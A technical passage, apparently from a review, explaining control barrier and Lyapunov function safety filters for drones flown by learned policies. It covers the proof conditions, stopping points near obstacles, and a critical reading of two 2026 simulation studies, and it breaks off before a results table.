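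The 2016 paper added the version based on h itself, partly because unbounded values are awkward for an onboard computer. The function h also remains meaningful outside the safe set, so a system can recover from a violation. The 2019 survey presents the program as a filter that changes an existing controller's command as little as possible. *Constrained Robot Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, by Rauscher, Kimmel and Hirche, shows that the same structure works with any nominal control law and any number of constraints for robots with limits on joints, workspace, speed or force.

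### Why the policy drops out of the proof

The proof uses the starting value of h, the model of motion, and the fact that the command sent to the drone satisfies the barrier condition, but not the policy's network weights, reward or training environment. In the worked example, the filter returns 2.1 metres per second whether the policy proposes 6 or 60, and it would do the same if a random number generator had produced those proposals.

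This independence has a technical limit. The quadratic program's objective includes the nominal command, so a policy that jumps between commands can make the filtered command jump too. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a program combining a barrier with a goal has a Lipschitz continuous solution. Neural networks built from the usual layers are Lipschitz continuous in their inputs, so such jumps are rarely the main worry.

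The theorem does not strictly apply to a policy with memory, such as the Crazyflie controller that reads its last 32 observations, because the policy's output depends on more than the current state. The exponential argument still applies when α is a constant, because it only requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment along a well-defined trajectory.

Because the proof does not depend on the policy, the safety claim rests on the filter's model, which consists of f, g, h and the measurements used in them. If a drone moves to a site with denser obstacles and h includes all of them, the policy may fly badly but the proof still holds. If the drone's sensors miss thin poles at the new site, or if it carries a heavier load and responds more slowly, both the policy and the filter may be wrong. Retraining the policy would not repair the proof. An engineer would have to correct the filter's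 model or show that its errors are small enough to tolerate.

### The theorem's five conditions

The guarantee holds for a real flight only if all of these conditions do:

1. An allowed command always exists. At every state the drone reaches, some command within the vehicle's limits must satisfy every barrier condition. When the command is a velocity and the obstacles are stationary, hovering always qualifies, because it gives h' = 0 for every obstacle at once. A drone that commands acceleration cannot stop instantly, so it has no such fallback, and it also needs a high-order barrier condition, which takes its speed into account.

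2. The flight starts inside the safe set. If h(0) is negative, the theorem promises only that the drone will get ever closer to the safe set, and it may already have hit something. The condition applies afresh whenever the filter adds an obstacle during the flight. Rahmadiansah's filter can ignore obstacles beyond a chosen distance, and he points out that this distance must be large enough for the filter to include an obstacle before the drone is approaching it too fast.

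3. The motion model is right. The functions f and g must describe how the drone actually responds. Engineers often simplify them on purpose, and Cohen, Molnar and Ames, in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, explain how to build barrier functions from reduced models of flying, legged and wheeled robots.

4. The state and the obstacles are known. The filter calculates h from measurements and a map. If the obstacle in the worked example really required a clearance of 2.5 metres instead of 2, every step of the filter's arithmetic would still be correct, and the drone would end up half a metre too close.

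5. The filter applies its correction continuously. The proof needs the inequality to hold at every instant, but a computer solves the program at intervals and holds the command in between. At 50 corrections per second, the drone in the example moves about 4 centimetres before the next one. That hardly matters 3 metres from the border, but it could matter at higher speed or closer in.

Meeting condition 1 depends partly on finding the right h, and there is no general method for doing so. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes systematic design as an open problem, and *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) notes that whether a general safe set has a CBF at all has received limited attention. One method in the 2019 survey starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking. The designer defines h at each state as the smallest clearance the drone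 would have during the manoeuvre if it began there. Under mild conditions this h is a valid CBF, and the manoeuvre itself always provides an allowed command. However, the resulting safe set is smaller, and calculating h may require simulating the manoeuvre. Other researchers train a neural network to represent h.

When condition 3 has small errors, the filter can still limit a violation, even if it doesn't prevent one. Suppose an unmodelled drift pushes the drone in the example towards the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second while the policy still proposes (6, 0). The drone crosses the border, h becomes negative, and the filter commands a retreat. The drone stops 44 centimetres inside the border, where the retreat cancels the drift. A designer who knew the largest possible drift could have included those 44 centimetres in d.

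Xu and colleagues extend the theory to errors in the motion model. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) extends it to combinations of command limits, disturbances and the intervals between corrections. These extensions replace an exact assumption with a bounded error, so the engineer still has to justify the bound.

### Arrival, efficiency and hazards missing from h

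The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety for programs in 1977. In that tradition, *safety* means that bad things do not happen, and *liveness* means that good things eventually do. The barrier theorem concerns only safety, so the drone in the worked example satisfies it even while hovering in front of the obstacle forever. Similarly, the car in the 2014 cruise-control paper will stay in the safe set but may not achieve its control objective. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* studies stopping points that the filter itself can create.

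The theorem also does not guarantee an efficient flight. The filter makes the smallest possible change to the current command, and its optimization problem has no term for how that change affects the rest of the flight. As a result, the drone can brake almost to a halt when a slight turn several seconds earlier might have made that unnecessary.

Because it intervenes so little, the filter may also let the drone use up all the clearance. In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the filtered drone came within 0 to 1 millimetre of the permitted limit, while the unfiltered controller crossed it by more than 1.4 metres. Any distance the operator wants to keep in reserve has to be included in d from the start.

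Finally, the theorem covers only the hazards that h describes. If h depends only on horizontal distance to known cylinders, it doesn't account for an overhead cable, a second drone, the edge of the permitted airspace or an empty battery. A drone could hit the cable while h stayed positive. Engineers can add a function and a constraint for each hazard, but there must then be a command that satisfies all the constraints at once.

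## Lyapunov functions, reaching the goal, and the conflict with avoidance

A drone that hovers forever in front of an obstacle satisfies the barrier theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the drone reaches its goal. Control engineers prove arrival with a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the goal and must keep decreasing. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 to study whether a disturbed system returns to rest.

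### The Lyapunov condition

Let V be a smooth function of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It is a *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) if, at every state, some allowed command achieves

V' ≤ −γ(V)

where γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the goal, so V has to keep falling until the drone gets there. As with a barrier, substituting the control-affine model turns the condition into a linear inequality in the command.

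Lyapunov's own method tests a system that has no commands left to choose. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag separately extended it to systems with commands in 1983. Artstein proved that a control-affine system has a smooth CLF exactly when some control law, continuous except perhaps at the goal, brings it to the goal. In 1989 Sontag published an explicit formula for such a law. With a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g, the command is

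u = −[(a + √(a² + ‖b‖⁴))/‖b‖²]b

and zero where b = 0. For a drone that commands its velocity, with V equal to half the squared distance to the goal, the formula reduces to flying straight at the goal with a speed proportional to the distance.

Hovering violates the Lyapunov condition everywhere except at the goal. Like a barrier, a Lyapunov function confines the drone to a region. V never rises, so the drone stays in a disc around the goal and never gets farther away than it was at the start. But there may be obstacles inside that disc.

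### A bound on the arrival time

From here on, d is the drone's distance to the goal, not the clearance around an obstacle. Naeem and Haque use V = d²/2 and γ(V) = k√V, where k is a positive constant. Since V' = d·d' and √V = d/√2, the condition becomes

d·d' ≤ −kd/√2

and dividing by d gives d' ≤ −k/√2. The drone must close in on the goal at a speed of at least k/√2, however far away it is. After a time t, its distance is at most d(0) − kt/√2, so it arrives no later than

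t = √2·d(0)/k

With k = 2√2, the required closing speed is 2 metres per second, so a drone that starts 10 metres away arrives within 5 seconds.

The square root is there because the drone's speed is limited. If γ(V) were cV for some constant c, the required closing speed would be cd/2, which grows with distance and would exceed any speed limit if the drone started far enough away. With the square root, a drone with top speed v_max can always comply if k is less than √2·v_max. For a moving target, Naeem and Haque first subtract the target's top speed from v_max.

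The required speed also stays the same up to the goal, where the drone would have to stop instantly. Naeem and Haque avoid this by ending the flight once the drone is within a chosen distance of the goal.

### Both conditions in one program

The 2014 paper on cruise control put a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition into the same quadratic program. With a nominal command, the general form is

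minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² + ½pδ²

subject to V' ≤ −γ(V) + δ and h' ≥ −α(h)

δ is the slack and p is the penalty on it. Without a policy, u_nom is zero and the program's solution is the smallest command that meets both conditions.

The Lyapunov condition needs slack because it can conflict with the barrier condition. When an obstacle lies between the drone and its goal, the Lyapunov condition may require forward motion that the barrier condition forbids, and without slack the program would have no solution. Designers relax the Lyapunov condition because arriving late is better than crashing. If h is a valid CBF, the relaxed program always has a solution, at least when h already accounts for the vehicle's limits and no other hard constraints apply. Naeem and Haque also put slack on the constraints that keep the drone inside the arena, which leaves the obstacle condition as the only safety condition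 without slack.

Slack costs the drone its guarantee of arrival. The inequality for the distance becomes

d' ≤ −k/√2 + δ/d

and as soon as δ reaches kd/√2, the drone may stand still. The program charges for this at every step but puts no limit on how long it lasts. Naeem and Haque introduce their Lyapunov function to ensure that the drone continuously converges on its destination, but the program they solve does not enforce that.

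The program uses some slack even in open space. A squared penalty is very small for small violations, so whenever the policy's command falls short of the Lyapunov condition, the program corrects only part of the shortfall. For a velocity-controlled drone with no other constraint active, the fraction left uncorrected is 1/(1 + pd²). With p = 1, that is about 1 per cent at 10 metres from the goal and 99 per cent at 10 centimetres, so the last part of the approach depends almost entirely on the policy.

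In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Xiao Tan and Dimos Dimarogonas give an example in which slack keeps the system from reaching its goal. A drift pushes the system away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. The smallest command that balances the penalty, which has weight p, leaves the system up to √(2/p) short of the goal. That distance is one unit for p = 2 and a tenth of a unit for p = 200.

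### A drone that stops in front of an obstacle

The obstacle from the previous section is centred at (5, 0) with a required clearance of 2 metres, and the goal is behind it at (10, 0). The drone is at (3, 0), on the border of the safe set. The policy's proposed command is (2, 0), which points straight at the goal, and k is 2√2.

At this point, h is zero and its gradient is (−4, 0), so the barrier condition is −4u₁ ≥ 0 and the drone must not move forward. The goal is 7 metres away, so the Lyapunov condition is −7u₁ ≤ −14 + δ. Without the slack δ, the drone would have to move forward at 2 metres per second or faster.

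The sideways speed u₂ appears in neither condition. Moving sideways would not reduce the slack and would take the command farther from the policy's proposal, so the solver leaves u₂ at zero. The solution is u = (0, 0) with δ = 14. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the solver returns the same answer, and the drone stays safe but never reaches the goal.

Raising the penalty p does not help, because no permitted command has a lower slack. Changing α does not help either, because h, and therefore αh, is zero at the border.

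### Round obstacles and flat walls

When only the barrier condition applies, a small sideways displacement from a gust of wind or sensor noise would be enough to free the drone from the stopping point. Suppose the drone sits slightly above the line from the obstacle's centre to the goal, and the policy still flies at the goal at 2 metres per second. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, and the remainder points along the border, away from the stopping point. A sideways displacement y grows at about 0.71y per second, so it doubles roughly every second. An offset of one centimetre becomes about a metre within 7 seconds, and the drone slides around the obstacle and flies on.

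If the round obstacle is replaced with a long wall whose near face, including the clearance, lies along x = 3, the filter again removes the forward part of the velocity. The remaining velocity points along the wall towards the spot directly opposite the goal. A drone y metres from that spot moves back towards it at about 0.29y metres per second when y is small, halving the distance every 2.4 seconds. A nudge therefore doesn't help unless it carries the drone past the end of the wall.

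*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) proves the general result behind these two cases. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the system stays put, and an *undesired* one is any other than the goal. For a drone controlled by velocity commands and a convex V, the combined program without a policy can create undesired equilibria only on the border of the safe set, at points where ∇V and ∇h are parallel. In the example, both gradients point directly away from the goal, and ∇V = c∇h with c = 7/4.

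Whether such a point attracts depends on curvature. It does if, along the border, the second derivative of V is greater than c times the second derivative of h. For the round obstacle these numbers are 1 and 3.5, so the point does not attract. For the wall, h = 3 − x has no curvature, the comparison is 1 against 0, and the point attracts. (The theorem as printed requires the inequality in all directions, but its proof uses only directions along the border.)

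A round obstacle can also trap the drone if V has the wrong shape. Reis and colleagues simulated V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), which penalises sideways distance more heavily, with the goal at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The stopping point is at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal. It traps the system because the sideways weight, 6, is greater than the stopping point's distance from the goal divided by the obstacle's radius, 4.5/1.5 = 3. Even a system that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reached the goal.

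### How far the problem extends

The stopping points remain even without the Lyapunov condition. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a filter with only a barrier condition, placed behind a controller that would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no obstacles. The undesired equilibria this filter creates all lie on the border, and their positions do not depend on which valid h or α the designer picks.

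Mestres and colleagues showed that a single bounded obstacle in the plane produces an odd number of such points, and therefore at least one, provided that each point either attracts the system or is a *saddle*. A saddle draws the system in along one line and repels it elsewhere. If there is exactly one point, it is a saddle, as in the round example. They also found a non-convex obstacle that produces an attracting point for every nominal controller of this kind.

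The reason is topological. From some starting positions the system goes left around the obstacle, and from others it goes right. A smooth control law that depends only on the current state must change from one direction to the other somewhere, and on that dividing line it can steer the system neither way. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that, with a round obstacle, no smooth law of this kind can bring the system to the goal from every safe starting point.

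More complicated motion models allow other failures. Tan and Dimarogonas give an example system with a position and a velocity, in which the combined program creates two extra stopping points in open space when the penalty p is above about 0.15. With a lower penalty, the system stops on the border instead. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system that circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, but this requires a swirling drift that an ordinary drone would not have.

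### Remedies and their costs

Tan and Dimarogonas change the nominal command. If that command already satisfies the Lyapunov condition, as one from Sontag's formula does, the combined program creates no stopping points in open space, and the system reaches the goal from anywhere close enough to it. This adds no computation to the program. However, stopping points on the border can remain, and in their simulation the robot could still get stuck behind a round obstacle. The guarantee also excludes most learned policies, because ordinary training does not ensure that a policy satisfies a Lyapunov condition at every state.

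Reis and colleagues remove the border points by rotating V around the goal during flight. An extra constraint keeps ∇V and ∇h from lining up near the obstacle. In their simulations, every trajectory that the original program had trapped reached the goal with the new method. The method needs an elongated V, because rotating a circular one changes nothing, so V can't be the plain distance to the goal. It covers a single convex obstacle, and Tan and Dimarogonas object that the method assumes without proof that the enlarged program has a solution.

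A *circulation constraint* makes the drone move along the border when it gets close. Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function*, add the condition

T·u ≥ β

where T is a unit vector along the border, in a direction fixed in advance. The number β is positive near the obstacle and strongly negative far away, where the constraint has no effect. At (3, 0), with anticlockwise circulation and β = 0.5, the condition becomes u₂ ≤ −0.5. If only this and the barrier condition apply, the filter changes the proposal (2, 0) to (0, −0.5), and the drone sets off around the obstacle. In a simulation with five flying robots among trees and a wall, the robots reached their targets with the constraint and got stuck without it.

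The fixed direction may take the drone the longer way around the obstacle. The theory also assumes a single obstacle, so Gonçalves and colleagues had to merge 90 separate functions for obstacles, other robots and the edges of the space into one. It assumes velocity commands too. Finally, it assumes an even number of dimensions, because in three dimensions no continuous rule can assign a direction of travel along the surface to every point of a sphere. Their workaround for odd dimensions can leave the program without a solution. Even in the plane, the drone can stop at the distance where β = 0 if the policy's command points exactly against the circulation. *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives* (2024) extends the idea to the high-order barriers that acceleration commands require, but its algorithm has to calculate the equilibria first.

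Removing every undesirable stopping point would still not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) warns that a robot can circle near the border of a concave obstacle forever. One response is to give the controller memory, so that it commits to one side of the obstacle and switches only under set conditions. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) belongs to this line of work.

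A global planner avoids the conflict by choosing a route around the obstacle before the filter has to intervene. In the example, it could add a waypoint at (5, 3) and measure V to the waypoint first and then to the goal. From a start at (0, 0), both legs stay at least 2.57 metres from the obstacle's centre, and the route is 11.7 metres long instead of 10. The Lyapunov and barrier conditions are compatible along each leg. But the planner needs a map that covers the whole obstacle, and it has to recalculate the route when something moves. If the map leaves out a wall, the drone can still get stuck in front of it.

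### Whether the policy can supply the detour

A learned policy could handle some of the planning. The training method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues rewards progress along the shortest path around obstacles, so the policy learns to fly away from the goal when necessary. The topological limit still applies to a smooth policy that uses only the current state, but in practice such a policy may fail to reach the goal only from a thin line of starting points. A policy that also receives past observations can use them to keep track of which way the drone was going.

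The Lyapunov condition can cancel such a detour because it changes any command whose closing speed is below k/√2, regardless of the reason for the command. A drone flying at 3 metres per second with k = 2√2 can head up to 48 degrees away from the goal before the condition changes its command. Reducing k to a quarter of that value widens the limit to 80 degrees, but raises the bound on arrival time for a 10-metre flight from 5 seconds to 20. No positive k allows the drone to back out of a dead end without slack.

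The long wall shows what happens when the policy and the Lyapunov condition disagree. Put the drone at (3, 3), with the goal still at (10, 0) and k = 2√2, and suppose that the policy has learned to follow the wall upwards to its end. It proposes (0, 2). The barrier again forbids forward motion, and the combined program chooses this sideways speed:

u₂ = (2 − 45.7p)/(1 + 9p)

With p = 0.01, the drone moves up at 1.4 metres per second and continues the detour, while with p = 0.1 it moves down at the same speed, back towards the stopping point. The policy's command is correct in both cases, but the program reverses it when p is above 0.044. So a heavy penalty on slack can prevent arrival, even though designers choose it to make arrival more likely.

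The same term tends to help around an isolated round obstacle, because moving around the border brings the drone closer to the goal. Naeem and Haque tested this situation, with spherical obstacles and V = d²/2. None of their simulated flights with the Lyapunov constraint ran out of time, although using that constraint without a barrier led to many more collisions. The result is good evidence for fields of scattered round obstacles, but weak evidence for walls, corridors or dead ends, where the theory predicts trouble.

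A designer can reduce the conflict by lowering p or k, by switching off the Lyapunov condition near obstacles, or by measuring V along a planned path. Some researchers train Lyapunov and barrier functions together so that they conflict less often. According to Kushwaha and Biron, whether both conditions can be met at once when the motion model is uncertain is an open problem for these combined methods.

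## Two tests of policies flown behind a filter in harder environments

In 2026, two groups trained a drone policy without a filter, then added one and counted how often the drone reached a goal in environments the policy had not been trained in. Zhang, Lei and colleagues published their study in February. They used a policy that steers by a depth camera and a filter with only barrier functions, and flew at up to 9 metres per second in simulation and 7.5 in a real forest. In May, Naeem and Haque moved a policy from a sparse simulated field to a crowded one, using a filter that combines a Lyapunov condition with barriers.

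### From a sparse field to a crowded one

Naeem and Haque trained their policy for a million steps, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The simulator placed the drone, its destination and the obstacles at random at the start of each episode. In 1,000 test episodes in the training field, the drone reached its destination 962 times and took 267 steps on average.

The reward uses *potential-based shaping*. At each step, the simulator adds the change in a potential Φ, a number that is higher in more promising states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such a bonus does not change which policy is best. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the bonus has to be γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s and s' are the states before and after the step (Bahrpeyma 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).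 Naeem and Haque leave out the γ, which adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to every step's reward, so the result holds only approximately for their policy. Their reward shortened the average test episode by almost 19 per cent compared with an earlier reward built from rules of thumb, but raised the success rate only from 95.6 to 96.2 per cent.

The test field is 100 units wide instead of 1,000 and has 50 obstacles instead of 25, which makes it 200 times as dense. A straight flight across it is a tenth as long, so the drone passes close to about 20 times as many obstacles as before.

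Naeem and Haque ran two versions of the test. In one, the drone starts at the bottom of the field, the goal is fixed at the top, and the obstacles are scattered between them. In the other, the goal moves at a constant speed within a central square 80 units on a side, which also contains the obstacles, and changes direction with a probability of 10 per cent.

### The program the drone solves at each step

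To build its obstacle constraint, the filter estimates a centre c and a radius that covers all the laser scanner's readings of nearby obstacles, and adds a safety margin to get the effective radius R. With the drone at position p, the barrier function is the familiar

h = ‖p − c‖² − R²

If the scanner detects nothing, there is no obstacle constraint at that step.

The program looks for a velocity v close to the one the policy proposes. Two constraints have no slack:

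- Obstacle: h' ≥ −αh.
- Speed: ‖v‖ ≤ v_max.

The others can give way at a heavy penalty:

- Goal: the drone must close in on its destination at k/√2 or faster, which is the Lyapunov condition for V = d²/2.
- Edges: the drone may approach each of the four edges of the field no faster than a constant times its distance from that edge.

If the constant for the edges is 1 per second, for example, a drone 5 units from the right-hand edge may fly towards it at up to 5 units per second. The four edges share one slack variable, and the goal has its own.

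The printed algorithm has no step for when the program has no solution. This can happen because the obstacle constraint may require a faster retreat than the speed limit allows.

### How fast the drone must be able to retreat

Naeem and Haque derive a condition on the drone's top speed that rules this conflict out. When the obstacle moves and its estimated radius changes, the rate of change of h gains two terms:

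h' = 2(p − c)·(v − c') − 2RR'

Here c' is the velocity of the obstacle's centre and R' is the rate at which the radius grows. At the border of the safe set, h is zero, the drone is exactly R from the centre, and the barrier condition is h' ≥ 0. Dividing by 2R gives

n·v ≥ n·c' + R'

where n is the direction from the obstacle to the drone. The left-hand side is the speed at which the drone retreats, and it can be at most v_max. The right-hand side is largest when the obstacle heads straight for the drone, and then equals the obstacle's speed plus R'. A permitted velocity therefore always exists at the border if

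v_max ≥ ‖c'‖ + R'

The barrier condition is easier to meet farther out, so the same top speed is enough there as long as R' is not negative. Every other constraint has slack, so the whole program has a solution under this condition.

Suppose an obstacle flies at the drone at 2 units per second. The drone scans every tenth of a second, and each scan reveals slightly more of the obstacle, so the estimated radius grows by 0.1 units per scan, or 1 unit per second, even though the obstacle's actual size hasn't changed. The drone therefore needs a top speed of at least 3 units per second.

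A designer may know how fast the obstacles can move, but it is harder to limit how fast the estimated radius can grow. The filter fits one circle to everything the scanner detects, so the radius might jump by 2 units in a single scan when a second obstacle comes into view. That is a growth rate of 20 units per second, and the drone would need a top speed of 22. The drone may also be inside the enlarged circle, where h is negative and the barrier condition requires an even faster retreat.

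### Results with a fixed and a moving goal

Naeem and Haque flew 100 episodes in each configuration. They started with the policy alone, first making one decision per second and then ten, and added the parts of the filter one at a time. The last row in each table removes the speed limit from the program, as a test of the condition on v_max. These are the results with a fixed goal:

| Configuration | Reached goal | Collided | Left the field | Ran out of time | Average steps |
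|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, 1 Hz | 44 | 2 | 51 | 3 | 102.84 |
| Policy alone, 10 Hz | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 74.95 |
| With Lyapunov condition | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 52.93 |
| With Lyapunov condition and barriers | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 59.52 |
| The same, without the speed limit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.55 |

With a moving goal, the full filter did almost as well:

| Configuration | Reached goal | Collided | Left the field | Ran out of time | Average steps |
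|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, 1 Hz | 65 | 4 | 14 | 17 | 157.25 |
| Policy alone, 10 Hz | 79 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 118.85 |
| With Lyapunov condition | 59 | 38 | 3 | 0 | 45.88 |
| With Lyapunov condition and barriers | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 55.52 |
| The same, without the speed limit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.91 |

The policy failed in the crowded field mostly by flying out of it. With a fixed goal and one decision per second, it left the field in 51 episodes and hit an obstacle in only 2. It had trained in a field ten times as wide, which probably had room for wide detours. Increasing the rate to ten decisions per second raised the number of successes from 44 to 73 without a filter, so comparing the first row with the fourth overstates the filter's effect.

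The second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, the full filter adds 26 successes with a fixed goal: 22 from flights that no longer leave the field, 1 from a flight that no longer runs out of time, and 3 from avoided collisions. With a moving goal, it adds 19 successes, of which 1 is an avoided collision. This comparison slightly understates how many collisions the filter prevents, because a drone that has left the field can no longer hit anything in it. Even so, the headline figure of 99 per cent mostly reflects the drone staying in the field and reaching its goal, and much less its avoiding obstacles the policy would have hit.

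The third row shows why the Lyapunov condition needs the barriers. Alone, the condition raises collisions from 4 to 24 with a fixed goal and from 3 to 38 with a moving one, where it also makes the policy less successful overall. It probably causes these collisions by overriding the policy's detours. Adding the barriers removes nearly all of them but lengthens episodes by 7 to 10 steps on average. Part of that increase is probably an artefact, because flights that end in a crash tend to be short and may lower the average in the third row.

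### Why three flights still ended in a collision

With the full filter, the drone collided once when the goal was fixed and twice when the goal moved. There would have been no collisions if the barrier theorem's assumptions had held throughout. Naeem and Haque included runs without the speed limit to test whether the limit sometimes kept the drone from retreating fast enough to satisfy the obstacle constraint. Those runs had no collisions, which fits that explanation.

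The evidence is thin, however, because a filter that crashed once in 100 flights on average would have about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 flights without a collision. Other causes could also have contributed to the collisions. The filter corrects the velocity only ten times a second, and an obstacle can come closer between corrections. The printed algorithm estimates each obstacle's centre and radius but lists no step for estimating its velocity, and a filter without that velocity would react late to an obstacle flying towards the drone. Logs of the program's constraints just before each collision would help distinguish these causes.

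An unlimited top speed also removes the conflict only in theory, because no real drone has one. The perfect score in the last row, which assumes unlimited speed, suggests that in a real design v_max should be large compared with the speed of the obstacles, or the estimate of their size should change slowly.

### The missing run without the learned policy

The simulated drone stays at one height, so it cannot climb over an obstacle, which makes the task harder. But it also doesn't have to tilt before it brakes, which makes the task much easier. Naeem and Haque name moving to a real environment as a next step.

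The most serious gap in the design is that every configuration includes the policy, so the results cannot show how much the policy contributed to the 99 successes. This matters more here than for most filters, because the program can fly the drone to its goal by itself. If the nominal velocity is zero, the Lyapunov condition still requires the drone to close in on the goal, and the barriers still deflect it around obstacles. Because the penalty on slack is heavy, the drone would fly at almost the full required speed until it was near the goal. A run without the policy, using a nominal command of zero or one that points straight at the goal, would have taken little extra work.

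Other studies have made such runs with different filters. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests filters on a simulated quadrotor in a forest. A conventional controller that ignores obstacles flies the quadrotor straight towards its goal, so every evasive manoeuvre comes from the filter. The success rate was 91.5 and 90.5 per cent with two barriers learned by neural networks, and 58.5 per cent with a hand-tuned barrier, for which most of the failures were collisions. In an environment outside the range used to train the barriers, the success rate was 90.5 and 88.5 per cent with the learned barriers and 45.0 per cent with the hand-tuned one.

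*Policy Library CBF* (2026) used an ordinary feedback controller to steer a three-dimensional quadrotor model towards the goal among 48 moving obstacles. The paper's filter simulates 14 courses of action over the next 0.75 seconds, including stopping and following the controller's own plan. All 100 trials succeeded, compared with 85 for a filter with a single fallback manoeuvre.

These filters are more elaborate than Naeem and Haque's and the scenes are different, so the results cannot be used to predict what would happen if Naeem and Haque removed their policy. They do show that a filter paired with a controller that has no learning can succeed in at least nine flights out of ten. A 99 per cent success rate with a learned policy is therefore no evidence that the learning was necessary. The forest results also suggest that the choice of barrier can matter more than the policy, since changing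 the barrier while keeping the same obstacle-blind controller changed the success rate by more than 45 percentage points in the new environment.

### A camera-guided policy at higher speeds

Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained a policy for a quadrotor that has to tilt, brake and sense its surroundings. They used Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, with 1,000 quadrotors flying at once through 16 scenes of increasing obstacle density. To prepare the policy for real hardware, they imitated delay by replacing each command with the average over the past 60 to 80 milliseconds, and added noise of up to 10 per cent to the commands. The policy received noisy measurements, while a second network that helps score its actions during training received exact ones.

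The group rewarded the policy for progress along the shortest path and added a safety reward, based on a barrier function, that penalises flying too close to obstacles. They applied the filter only when they deployed the trained policy.

That filter uses a second-order barrier, the kind that acceleration commands require. The general method defines a second quantity, ψ = h' + α₁h, and applies the barrier condition to it: ψ' ≥ −α₂ψ. Written out, this is

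h'' + (α₁ + α₂)h' + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

and h'' contains the acceleration. If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, which means that h' ≥ −α₁h, and the ordinary barrier argument then keeps h from going negative. The drone must now start both outside the obstacle and slowly enough for ψ not to be negative.

Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall 5 metres away, h is the distance to the wall, and both constants are 2 per second. These values are illustrative, not the group's settings. The condition limits the forward acceleration to 20 − 4v, where v is the speed. At 3 metres per second, the drone may still accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared. At 5 it may no longer speed up, at 7 it must brake at 8 metres per second squared, and at 9 it must brake at 16, more than one and a half times the acceleration due to gravity. The program that Zhang, Lei and colleagues print has no limit on what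 the motors can deliver, so it would return the command to brake at 16 whether or not the drone could carry it out.

### What the filter added at each speed

The group tested four configurations in eight scenes that they had kept out of training, each 64 metres long, 32 wide and 3 high. They flew 50 trials per scene, which makes 400 flights for every figure in this table of success rates, in per cent:

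| Configuration | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for straight-line progress | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Reward for progress along the shortest path | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| The same, with the safety reward | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
| The same, with the safety reward and the filter | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

The last two rows show the effect of the filter alone. It helped at every speed, but it prevented a smaller share of failures at higher speeds. At 5 metres per second, it prevented all 24 failures. At 7, it prevented about half, reducing them from 191 to 100. At 9, it reduced them only from 251 to 210, and more than half of the flights still failed.

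Slower flight does not explain the gains, because average speed fell only slightly at a target of 7 metres per second, from 6.99 to 6.79, and rose at a target of 9, from 8.70 to 9.00.

The safety reward, by contrast, raised the success rate more than the filter did at 3 and 5 metres per second, but lowered it at 7 and 9. Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute this to inertia. At high speed, a small change in the command greatly changes the remaining clearance, and a network has trouble learning such a sharp boundary from penalties alone. They say the filter compensates for the network's errors, and the rise in success rate from 52.25 to 75 per cent at 7 metres per second supports this.

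*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) tested learned policies in crowds of increasing size and found a different balance between reward and filter. With 20 obstacles, a barrier-based reward raised the success rate from 80.6 to 84.4 per cent, a filter behind the original policy raised it to 89.2, and using both raised it to 90.2. All four configurations did worse as the crowd grew, and about one flight in ten still ended in a collision with the filter in use. The paper's explanation is that several constraints can become incompatible when the vehicle's commands have limits, and that a computer that makes corrections at intervals only approximates the continuous theory.

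Zhang, Lei and colleagues do not separate failures by cause, which makes those that still occurred behind the filter difficult to interpret. At 3 metres per second, 45 flights failed. If the drone hit something on those flights, the filter failed at the speed where collisions were easiest to prevent. If it hovered in front of a dead end until time ran out, the filter worked as the theorem guarantees and the policy was at fault. The group suggests that slow flight can cause hesitation near complicated obstacles, which would fit the second explanation, but a success rate is not enough to confirm it. By contrast, *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a study of visual navigation around moving people, reports the share of trials without any collision, whether or not the robot reached its goal, and a breakdown of the failures.

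### Harder scenes and real trees

The group also compared the full system with two existing ones in four more difficult simulated environments. Some contained random cylinders, ellipsoids and boxes. Others used Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics, to generate the obstacles. Each system flew ten trials per environment at each speed, so the success rates below, in per cent, each rest on 40 flights:

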